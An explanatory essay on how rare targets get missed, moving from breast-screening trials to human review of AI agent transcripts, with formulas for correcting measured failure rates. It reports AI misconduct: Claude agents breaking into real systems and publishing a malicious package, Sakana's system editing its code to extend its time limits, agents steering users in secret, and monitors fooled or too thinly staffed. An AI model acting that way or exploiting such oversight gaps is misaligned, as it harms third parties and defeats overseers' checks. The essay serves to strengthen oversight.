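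*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that applied AI systems to old screening mammograms. Two of the largest tested Transpara, which scores the risk of cancer up to a maximum of 10. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the counts in the review.

| Study and cut-off | Prevalence in all mammograms | Share passed to people | Prevalence in that pile | Cancers left out |
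|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, score of 5 | 0.98% | 38% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Norway, score of 9 | 0.78% | 10% | 6.0% | 22% |

Enrichment increases the number of cancers found only if the extra cancers radiologists find in the enriched pile outnumber those they would have found among the cases they no longer see. If they would find 70% of all cancers in the full pile, they would have to find 77% of those in the Danish pile or 90% of those in the Norwegian one to find the same number. The radiologists in Evans's mammography study found only 88% even when half the cases had cancer, so 90% at a prevalence of 6% looks unattainable.

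This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because the cancers left out include many that the radiologists had also missed and that were found only after a normal reading. Removing those does less harm than removing cancers a person would have found. The same trade-off would arise if software filtered an AI system's transcripts before experts read them.

### The MASAI trial

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest randomised test of machine sorting in breast screening, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening supported by the AI system Transpara. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start and, for scores of 8 and above,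 could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was in each group would need more evidence to flag a low-risk mammogram, which would reduce false alarms, and less to flag a high-risk one, which would reduce misses.

| Risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Rate |
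|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

Sorting made cancer about twelve times as common in the top group as in the AI group as a whole, and far rarer in the lowest group, which held three-quarters of the mammograms. Each mammogram in the lowest group was read by only one radiologist, who had good reason to expect no cancer. The six cancers found there don't show how many the group contained, because radiologists who were reluctant to report cancer would also find few.

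In the full trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and the radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They still used their own judgment. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

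The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (p = .031), and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

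Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period if screening had missed them. Some may be dangerous tumours that radiologists caught early, and others may have grown too slowly to matter. Similar cancers that nobody noticed in the double-reading group do not count as misses, so that group's true hit rate was probably lower than 73.8%.

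MASAI is good evidence that the whole package works at least as well as double reading, with much less work. It does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the AI group also differed from the other in the risk scores, the marks on the images, the number of readers and the instruction about the top 1%. The radiologists also had separate evidence from the machine about each mammogram. If they had only become more lenient, they should have raised more false alarms along with their hits, and overall they did not.

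To isolate the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to place the same cancers in sorted and unsorted piles, hide the scores and marks, and keep the number of readers the same. Any difference in the hit rate would then come from how often the radiologists encountered a cancer.

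## Expert reviewers looking for rare failures in AI systems

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, for example by running code, searching the web or editing files. Companies that run agents also use software to sort records of this work, but their staff read only a small part of the sorted records. The experts who read them may be looking for something rare, as radiologists are. But nearly all the evidence on rare targets comes from studies that use images, so applying it to AI review is mostly inference.

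### What reviewers read and what they look for

Reviewers call the record of an agent's work a transcript. According to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript usually contains the instruction the agent received, its running commentary, its calls to other software and what that software returned. It can fill dozens of pages.

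AISI reads transcripts because a pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes, does not show why the agent failed the others. The agent may have refused a task or misused a tool, or the test may have had a bug. Two agents with the same pass rate can also differ in how often they misreport their progress or do something disruptive.

In an early case study, AISI examined agents built on nine models as they attempted 71 hacking exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to call one every turn. These failures were common enough that the low prevalence effect should hardly affect a reviewer looking for them.

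Dangerous failures are much rarer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The four incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

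Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real, and to "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task. To spot recklessness, a reviewer has to compare what the agent knew at each step with what it did next, because no single line of a transcript shows it the way an outline on an X-ray shows a weapon.

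### How few cases reach people

A transcript can reach a reviewer in several ways. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists informal monitoring by staff during ordinary work, automatic monitoring of past coding sessions, monitoring of proposed code changes, and reports from outside users. A company can also search old transcripts after an incident or draw a random sample. A random sample keeps the natural prevalence, so it is representative but usually contains no rare failures. If one transcript in 100,000 contains a dangerous failure, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any.

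At the largest companies, most cases that reach safety reviewers seem to come from automated flags. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered and summarised the flags. The team works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and the software that monitors them. The first figure comes from an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development and the second from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, so the ratio is accurate only if both documents cover the same flags.

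Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, and from that rate Pistillo and colleagues estimate a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. That would mean people review at most about one transcript in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and exclude anything odd that engineers notice while they work. Pistillo and colleagues also infer that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the internal coding sessions run by OpenAI's agents went to people for review.

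Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how rare a serious failure can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among tests with internet access that the scan had left out. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

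None of these break-ins is evidence that a reviewer overlooked a failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident known at the time dated from April, and the fourth turned out to date from January. The office suggested that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents. Better reviewers can't catch failures in transcripts they are never given. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that automatic monitoring of past sessions now covered most internal use of its most advanced agents.

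### When the queue is not low-prevalence

A reviewer who reads only what the filters pass on may see many failures or almost none. Suppose 100 million transcripts contain 100 serious failures, and a monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including 80 of the failures. Still, only 0.08% of the flagged transcripts contain a failure. A second filter then chooses 50 of them for a person to read. If 20 of the 50 contain a failure, prevalence is 40%, and rarity should hardly affect the reviewer. If only one does, prevalence is 2%, a level at which people in laboratory search tasks miss a large share of targets.

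In this invented example, even the better filter removes 80 of the 100 failures before the reviewer sees them, so the overall miss rate is at least 80% however skilled she is. The low prevalence effect therefore accounts for only a small share of the misses.

Prevalence also depends on what the reviewer counts as a target. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a faulty setting stopped the company's filter from blocking or logging dangerous biological content in contractors' conversations. After finding the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Staff checked the 62 that did not come from deliberate attempts to provoke a model and found that none had given an attacker usable help.

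A queue of transcripts that a machine has labelled "high risk" may be full of dangerous biological content, because testers ask for it on purpose. But staff recognised no real misuse in the queue, so a reviewer looking for real misuse is at risk of the low prevalence effect despite the label on every transcript.

### How the job differs from screening

Reviewers who read random samples or poorly filtered flags will probably miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. How much larger is unknown, because one in millions is far below any rate researchers have tested. Players of the Airport Scanner game had more practice with even its rarest objects than most reviewers have had with break-ins.

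Feedback could make reviewers more or less willing to call something a failure. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses a flag may never find out, but if she passes one on, the investigation may prove her wrong. If so, most of the mistakes she hears about are false alarms, which should make her less willing to pass flags on, as at an airport checkpoint. A reviewer who gets no feedback may instead start to count borderline cases as failures. In the experiment with research proposals, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical ones became rare. That task is more like transcript review than a search for knives is, because people read text at their own pace and decided whether it crossed a vague line. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the company tells its reviewers.

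The time each case takes is a clearer reason to expect misses. A radiologist can read an X-ray in about a minute. A transcript as long as an 80,000-word novel takes between five and six hours to read at 240 words a minute, and 50 of them would take one person about seven working weeks. Reviewers therefore have to skim or rely on summaries. Those who skim may stop before they reach the failure, and no amount of time spent on a summary will reveal the failure if the software left out the relevant step.

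Delay is also a problem, because an agent can keep acting while people review what it has done. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week. Reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency, but only by spending less time on each case.

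Reviewers look for many kinds of failure, and some are not clearly defined. Searchers found rare knives more easily than rare gas cans, which came to mind less readily. By analogy, reviewers should find refusals and stolen passwords more easily than a failure that no list mentions. Anthropic says it did not anticipate the break-ins in its tests before release. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within the permitted systems.

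When categories are vague, reviewers can also find a failure and misjudge it. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers later reran the Mythos 5 model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence. The model's behavior barely changed as the signs that its environment was real became clearer, until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The July reviewers had found the right transcripts but accepted the agent's account of them. New experiments prompted their change of mind, so it is not an example of a category widening as its members become rare.

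An automated system has flagged most transcripts in the safety queue as possible failures. These flags should make reviewers more willing to report a failure in the transcripts they see, as AI prompts do for people reading mammograms. This advantage could fade if nearly every flagged transcript turns out to be harmless.

Automated monitors help human reviewers most when the two make different mistakes. Anthropic's tests showed that new monitors would have caught two of the first three incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, much as it had led the company's staff to do in July. Other safeguards Anthropic tested would have blocked that incident.

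Reviewers may also rely on an AI's recommendation. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, researchers secretly told people's AI agents to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone does not show how much the agents influenced them, because they might have chosen the same option unaided in some of those cases.

### Physicians who checked AI drafts

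The closest direct evidence about people comes from medicine. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians reportedly caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They had the medical knowledge to recognise a bad reply, so knowledge of the subject may not be enough.

Rarity within the study probably doesn't explain so many misses. A physician in an experiment can read only a limited number of drafts, so even a few planted errors make up a much larger share than the 1% or less that screeners face. At 10% prevalence, people searching for tools missed fewer than one in five of them. It seems more likely that the physicians trusted a fluent draft, read it for tone, or didn't compare it closely with the patient's record.

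The rarity of errors in the physicians' daily work may still have played a part. If they had learned from practice that AI drafts are usually fine, they may have expected few errors in the study, as the professionals in the blood-cell study may have done. To test this, researchers would have to plant the same errors in, say, 5% of the drafts for one group and 50% for another.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. AI judges, by contrast, detect omissions less reliably than false statements, which matters for filtered queues. Fox and colleagues edited notes of medical consultations, either removing a fact or making the note false by adding or altering something. They then tested whether eight designs of AI judge scored the flawed note below the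 intact one. Guessing would succeed half the time. The judges succeeded 79–94% of the time when the note contained something false, but only 50–63% of the time when something was missing.

If the monitors at AI companies have the same weakness, they will seldom flag an agent for an omission, such as not reporting a failed test. People might notice some of these omissions, but they will not see transcripts that the monitors do not flag. Fox and colleagues studied clinical notes, so applying their findings to AI monitors is also an inference.

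Their best remedy was to have the software list the facts from the consultation and check each one against the note. This caught 25% or 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the version, with false alarms on 3% or 6% of the complete notes. Reviewers might benefit from a similar list, because it replaces the question "is anything wrong here?" with questions that have definite answers. It would not help with failures nobody had thought to list.

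### Why rare errors discourage checking

A reviewer may also check less because checking seldom finds a failure. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled how a company can motivate people to oversee an AI system. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to ensure consistent checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A company may then rationally let the AI work unchecked, delay using it, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

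A simplified example, not taken from Bastani and Cachon, shows how this can happen. Suppose checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at $5, and her employer notices that she skipped the check only if an error gets through. If 10% of outputs contain an error, checking is worth her while only if she would lose at least $50 for missing one. If 1% do, that loss would have to be at least $500. If the employer planted an error in every tenth output, the amount would fall back to about $50, even if real errors were extremely rare.

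This incentive theory concerns only how much effort people choose to make. It does not predict that a conscientious reviewer will look straight at a failure and dismiss it, as searchers did with rare teddy bears and butterflies. Bastani and Cachon also favour AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones, much as they can when mammograms are sorted by risk.

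Even someone who needs no motivating should check less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should check an AI's draft to keep the total cost in time as low as possible, including the time that missed errors cost later. Suppose that an error, if there is one, takes an average of κ minutes to find, and that the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). An error she finds costs R minutes to repair, and one she misses costs c minutes. If a share q of the drafts contain an error, the best checking time is

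V* = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

When the error rate q is below q†, checking takes more time than it saves, so the best checking time, V*, is zero. Above q†, the reviewer misses a share e^(−V*/κ) = q†/q of the errors, and this share rises as errors become rarer. The table uses Lijo's example, with κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes, which makes q† about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed |
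|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% |

The miss rate rises here without any bias, because the checker sensibly stops sooner. It rises less when misses do more harm, which also lowers the best decision criterion. To keep the miss rate at 10% when 0.5% of drafts contain an error, missing an error would have to be as bad as losing about 10,000 minutes, or roughly 170 hours. A break-in at another company could easily do that much harm, but a wrong figure in a routine memo usually would not. The model assumes that the checker knows the error rate and that each draft contains at most one error that matters.

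#### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo, an independent researcher, also tested what happens when the checker assumes the wrong error rate. The checker in this October 2026 experiment was an AI model, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

The model reviewed short briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' financial filings. It could look up one line of a filing at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as a loss of 3 minutes and each error it let through as a loss of 10 hours. In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When the model learned the true error rate of 30%, it let none of the 12 through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and let nine wrong figures through.

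The reviewer missed these errors only because it didn't look up the lines that exposed them. Whenever it looked up such a line, it corrected the error. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped, and it still missed seven of the 12 errors.

The reviewer was arguably doing what its instructions implied. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so under those instructions a full check is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The experiment therefore shows how much harm an outdated error rate can do when a checker acts on it, but it does not show a low prevalence effect, because the true error rate was the same in both conditions. People may also respond differently, since in some visual searches they relied more on how often they had recently found a target than on what they were told to expect.

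### Knowing the subject and knowing how to review

An AI company might ask a biologist to review an agent's work in biology. She would know the subject, but she would also need to know how agents fail and how to search a long record for signs of failure. Radiologists develop subject knowledge and search skill together because they train on many images with known outcomes.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on ordinary research tasks. Some agents appeared to finish a task, but closer review showed that the result rested on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A biologist can tell that misaligned data make a result worthless, but knowing that agents can turn such data into a tidy graph helps a reviewer suspect the problem.

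Passi and Singh also describe a 2024 failure in a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An expert in the experiment's subject might find nothing wrong with the results, but a reviewer who knows that agents sometimes get round their constraints would check whether the limits had changed.

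Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent. Their fieldwork can reveal kinds of failure that researchers would not think to include in an experiment, but it does not measure how often reviewers miss them.

Among screeners, expertise seems to reduce misses mainly by making targets easier to tell from harmless cases. Subject knowledge should help reviewers in the same way with errors of substance, such as a wrong dose or an invalid statistical test, but it should help less with recklessness or a concealed shortcut. Few people have probably seen many of the most serious failures, so even experienced reviewers may find them hard to tell from ordinary behaviour. The calculations for hypothetical searchers suggest that rarity increases misses most when targets are hard to distinguish in this way.

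### Testing the reviewers

Giving reviewers cases with known answers is the obvious way to measure how much they miss. Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way, placing known failures of varying severity in real transcripts and measuring how many the monitors missed. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues wrote that nobody had run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back up these monitors. They report that Anthropic acknowledges it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

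Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and publishing the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They cite the fictitious weapons that airport officers see on their screens, and the rule that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but withhold. They also suggest sending managers flawed proposals from AI agents to measure how often the managers reject them. Apollo runs such tests itself, so it has some interest in their adoption, but airports and laboratories already use similar ones.

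At Anthropic's volumes, a single score for the monitors and human reviewers combined would be a poor measure of the reviewers' performance. Suppose testers plant 100 flaws and the monitors flag 90. If people reviewed a random one in 2,000 flags, there would be only about a 4% chance that they would see any of the 90. Filters that favour serious cases would pass on more, but the score would still mostly measure the software. To measure the reviewers' performance, testers would also have to place flaws directly in their queue.

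Adding five transcripts with planted failures to a weekly queue of 50 would yield 100 known cases in 20 weeks. If reviewers missed 30, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would be about 22% to 40%, which is precise enough to tell a good review process from a poor one. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate detection in real work, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

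The planted cases would also make up 9% of everything the reviewers read, which could improve their performance and hide an effect of rarity. To measure that effect, testers would have to plant the same flaws at two rates and compare the results. At one planted case a week, collecting 100 would take almost two years, and the comparison would work only if real failures in the queue were also rare. A company could get an answer sooner by having reviewers read archived transcripts in special sessions, as the radiologists did with the mammograms, but the reviewers would then know that nothing depended on their answers.

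## How missed failures distort a measured failure rate

Suppose an AI company has people read a random sample of transcripts and publishes the share in which they reported a failure. That share may be too low because reviewers miss failures, or too high because they report harmless transcripts. If p is the true failure rate, h the reviewers' hit rate and f their false alarm rate, the reported rate is

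q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The table uses invented reviewers with h = 0.7 and f = 1%. The last column is p × h / q, a standard result that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests.

| True failure rate | Reported rate | Share of reports that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9% | 89% |
| 1% | 1.69% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1.07% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.7% |

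At a true rate of 0.1%, 100,000 transcripts contain 100 failures. These reviewers would report 70 of them, along with 999 harmless transcripts, so the published rate would be more than ten times too high even though they missed 30% of the failures. Misses and false alarms cancel out only at a true rate of about 3.2%. The published rate is too high when the true rate is below that, and too low when it is above.

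When failures are rare, the reported rate also barely changes even if the product improves a lot. If the company cut the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the reported rate would fall only from 1.07% to 1.01%.

### Correcting the reported rate

Anyone who knows h and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced this correction because the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for the failure rate of an AI system when another AI judges it. In the 0.1% row of the table, the correction turns the reported 1.07% back into 0.1%.

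Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula fails if h equals f. Reviewers then report the same share of harmless transcripts as of failures, so their reports contain no information about the true rate. If h is only slightly higher than f, dividing by the small difference magnifies errors in the other numbers.

That can distort comparisons between AI systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. With a correct answer as the target, one judge's h − f was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Applying one model's correction to both could rank the worse model first with high confidence. Human reviewers could cause the same problem if one system's failures are obvious and another's are subtle.

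Correcting the rate is also harder when failures are rare, because nearly all the reports are then false alarms and the result depends on a tiny difference between q and f. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and the company assumes that f is 1%. If f is really 0.9%, the corrected rate is −0.04%, which is impossible. If f is really 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.24%. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need about 38,000 transcripts that it already knew to be harmless.

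Edwards and colleagues give a real example from a survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false alarm rate, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in another study, one of whom had tested positive.

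An AI company can avoid much of this trouble by rechecking every report until it is sure which ones are real. This brings f close to zero, so the correction becomes q / h. But rechecking can also dismiss a real failure, so h has to be the hit rate of the whole process.

The equation can also show that an error rate measured in a test doesn't apply to real use. In its 2025 safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that a monitor had flagged deception in about 2.1% of the model's responses in a representative set of conversations. On an internal dataset, the monitor found 84% of the deceptive cases, and 81% of its flags were correct. If half of that dataset was deceptive, the monitor's false alarm rate there was about 20%. At that rate, it should have flagged about 20% or more of the responses in the representative set, rather than 2.1%.

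So either far fewer than half of the test cases were deceptive, or the harmless ones were harder to judge than ordinary conversations. If the 84% hit rate also holds for ordinary conversations, the true rate of deception could be anywhere from near zero (if almost every flag was false) to 2.5% (if no flag was false).

### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the reviewers never miss a failure, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of transcripts. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the usual upper 95% confidence limit.

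*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 3,000 transcripts with no observed failures, the upper limit is 0.10%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, a 2026 paper on AI evaluation, similarly reports 0 errors in 20 cases as an error rate of up to 13.9%.

Reviewers do miss failures, however. Veterinary researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection. According to Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, the chance of detecting at least one infected animal is

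1 − (1 − p × h)ⁿ

The limit therefore becomes 3 / (n × h). The hit rates below are illustrations, and the calculation assumes no false alarms.

| Hit rate | Upper limit after no failures in 3,000 transcripts | Transcripts needed for a limit of 0.10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 70% | 0.14% | about 4,300 |
| 50% | 0.20% | 6,000 |

Veterinary researchers can usually ignore false alarms because they follow up every positive test. A company that didn't check its reports would be left with about 30 false ones from 3,000 transcripts if its false alarm rate (f) were 1%. The method in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* allows for expected false alarms. With 30 reports and a hit rate of 70%, it gives an upper limit of about 0.44% on the failure rate, three times the limit for a company that has checked every report and found no real failure.

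All these limits also assume that the transcripts are independent. If 3,000 transcripts come from ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, the attempts at one task may fail or succeed together. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* adjusts for such groups by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (b − 1) × ρ, where b is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the cases within a group are. Dividing the size of an existing sample by the same factor gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With b = 10 and an invented ρ of 0.2, the 3,000 transcripts are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones. At a hit rate of 70%, the upper limit then rises from 0.14% to 0.40%.

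An upper limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate. A system with no failures in 300 transcripts has a limit of 1%, and one with none in 3,000 has a limit of 0.1%, but that doesn't mean the first system is ten times as dangerous. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as a precaution in later calculations can backfire.

When failures are very rare, finding none in 3,000 transcripts is almost no evidence of how rare they are. At a failure rate of one in a million, even perfect reviewers have a 99.7% chance of finding none, and at ten times that rate they still have a 97% chance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that below some failure rate, finding no harm in a test of any feasible size is not informative evidence of safety. That threshold applies to whatever the test counts as harm, so a definition that counts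 more events as harm may make them common enough to measure.

### Measuring the hit rate with seeded cases

Each of these corrections needs a hit rate, which a company can estimate from seeded cases. If reviewers find 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% margin of about ±13 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If the hit rate were 57%, the low end of that range, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean transcripts would be about 0.17% instead of 0.14%.

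This margin accounts only for chance error, and the larger risk is that the test differs from the real work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate changes, as long as h and f stay the same. That assumption may be reasonable for an AI judge that gets the same instructions every time. But the low prevalence effect means that people's hit rates change with prevalence. For example, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, and 30% in the clinic.

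Correcting a measured rate with results from a balanced test can make it less accurate. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, observers reported a tool in about 1.4% of displays when the true prevalence was 2%. Correcting that figure with their 90% hit rate and 0.70% false alarm rate from the 50% block would give 0.8%, which is even further from 2%. The correction would assume too high a hit rate and subtract false alarms that the observers did not make at 2% prevalence, when they were stricter about reporting a tool.

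Planting many failures in a real queue causes a milder version of the same problem. If 0.1% of transcripts contain a real failure, 5,000 transcripts contain about five, so planting 50 more makes failures about eleven times as common. The company could spread the 50 over about 50,000 transcripts, so that planted failures were no more common than real ones, but that would still double the prevalence.

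The measured hit rate also depends on which failures are used to test it. OpenAI tested the monitor it used for GPT-5.5 on real internal transcripts that staff had labelled. The monitor had a hit rate of 97.6% on 21 transcripts that staff considered clearly severe, but 69% on 63 borderline ones. To imitate a kind of failure that nobody had anticipated, OpenAI also removed the description of each kind from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it rated 95% at least one level below that. This matters because people mainly review the transcripts in the two highest levels.

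The 97.6% is also less precise than it looks because it is based on only 21 failures. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, which tests its consistency but doesn't add failures to the sample. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could have a true hit rate as low as 87%. A human reviewer's score could also overstate her hit rate if testers planted mostly clear examples of familiar failures, or understate it if they planted unusually subtle ones.

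### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A company can also estimate how many failures its reviewers missed without planting any. Two people independently read the same transcripts, and the company counts how many failures each found (n₁ and n₂) and how many both found (m). The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose Ada finds 30 failures, Ben finds 24, and 18 of these are failures they both found. Ada found 18 of Ben's 24, which suggests that she finds 75% of all failures. If her 30 failures are 75% of the total, there are 40. Together they found 36 different failures, so there are probably about four that neither of them found.

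Ecologists developed the method, capture–recapture, and epidemiologists use it to count patients. *Alzheimer's disease*, a study of one area in the south of France, compared 2,594 patients in a national register with 3,824 in health insurance records. Only 856 were in both, which gave an estimate of 11,588 patients in total, more than half of them in neither source.

The method requires the sources to be independent and every case to have the same chance of appearing in a given source, according to *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*. Reviewers are unlikely to meet the second condition, because some failures are harder to notice than others. Suppose 100 transcripts contain a failure, and two reviewers independently find 90% of the 60 obvious failures and 10% of the 40 hard ones. Each finds 58 failures, about 49 of which both find. The formula then estimates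 a total of 69 failures, although there are 100. Together the reviewers found about 67, so they appear to have missed about two when they actually missed about 33.

The overlap also makes each reviewer look better than she is. Each found about 84% of the failures the other found, but only 58% of all the failures. Low prevalence could worsen this if it makes both reviewers stop early or dismiss the same ambiguous steps.

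*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two are not enough to show whether they depend on each other. A third reviewer could likewise help, though all three may still miss the same kinds of failure. A different kind of check, such as a program that compares the agent's claims with the files it changed, might be more useful.

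With very few failures, chance becomes a problem too. If Ada finds three, Ben finds two and one is the same, the estimate is six, but if both of Ben's are among Ada's, it is three. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a version that avoids this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

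For three, two and none in common, this gives 11, but such a small count can't support a precise answer.

Even a flawed estimate may be better than assuming reviewers found everything. In the simulations in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, no method was unbiased in every scenario, but almost all came closer to the true total than a count of the distinct cases found. When reviewers tend to miss the same failures, the two-reviewer estimate is probably a minimum.
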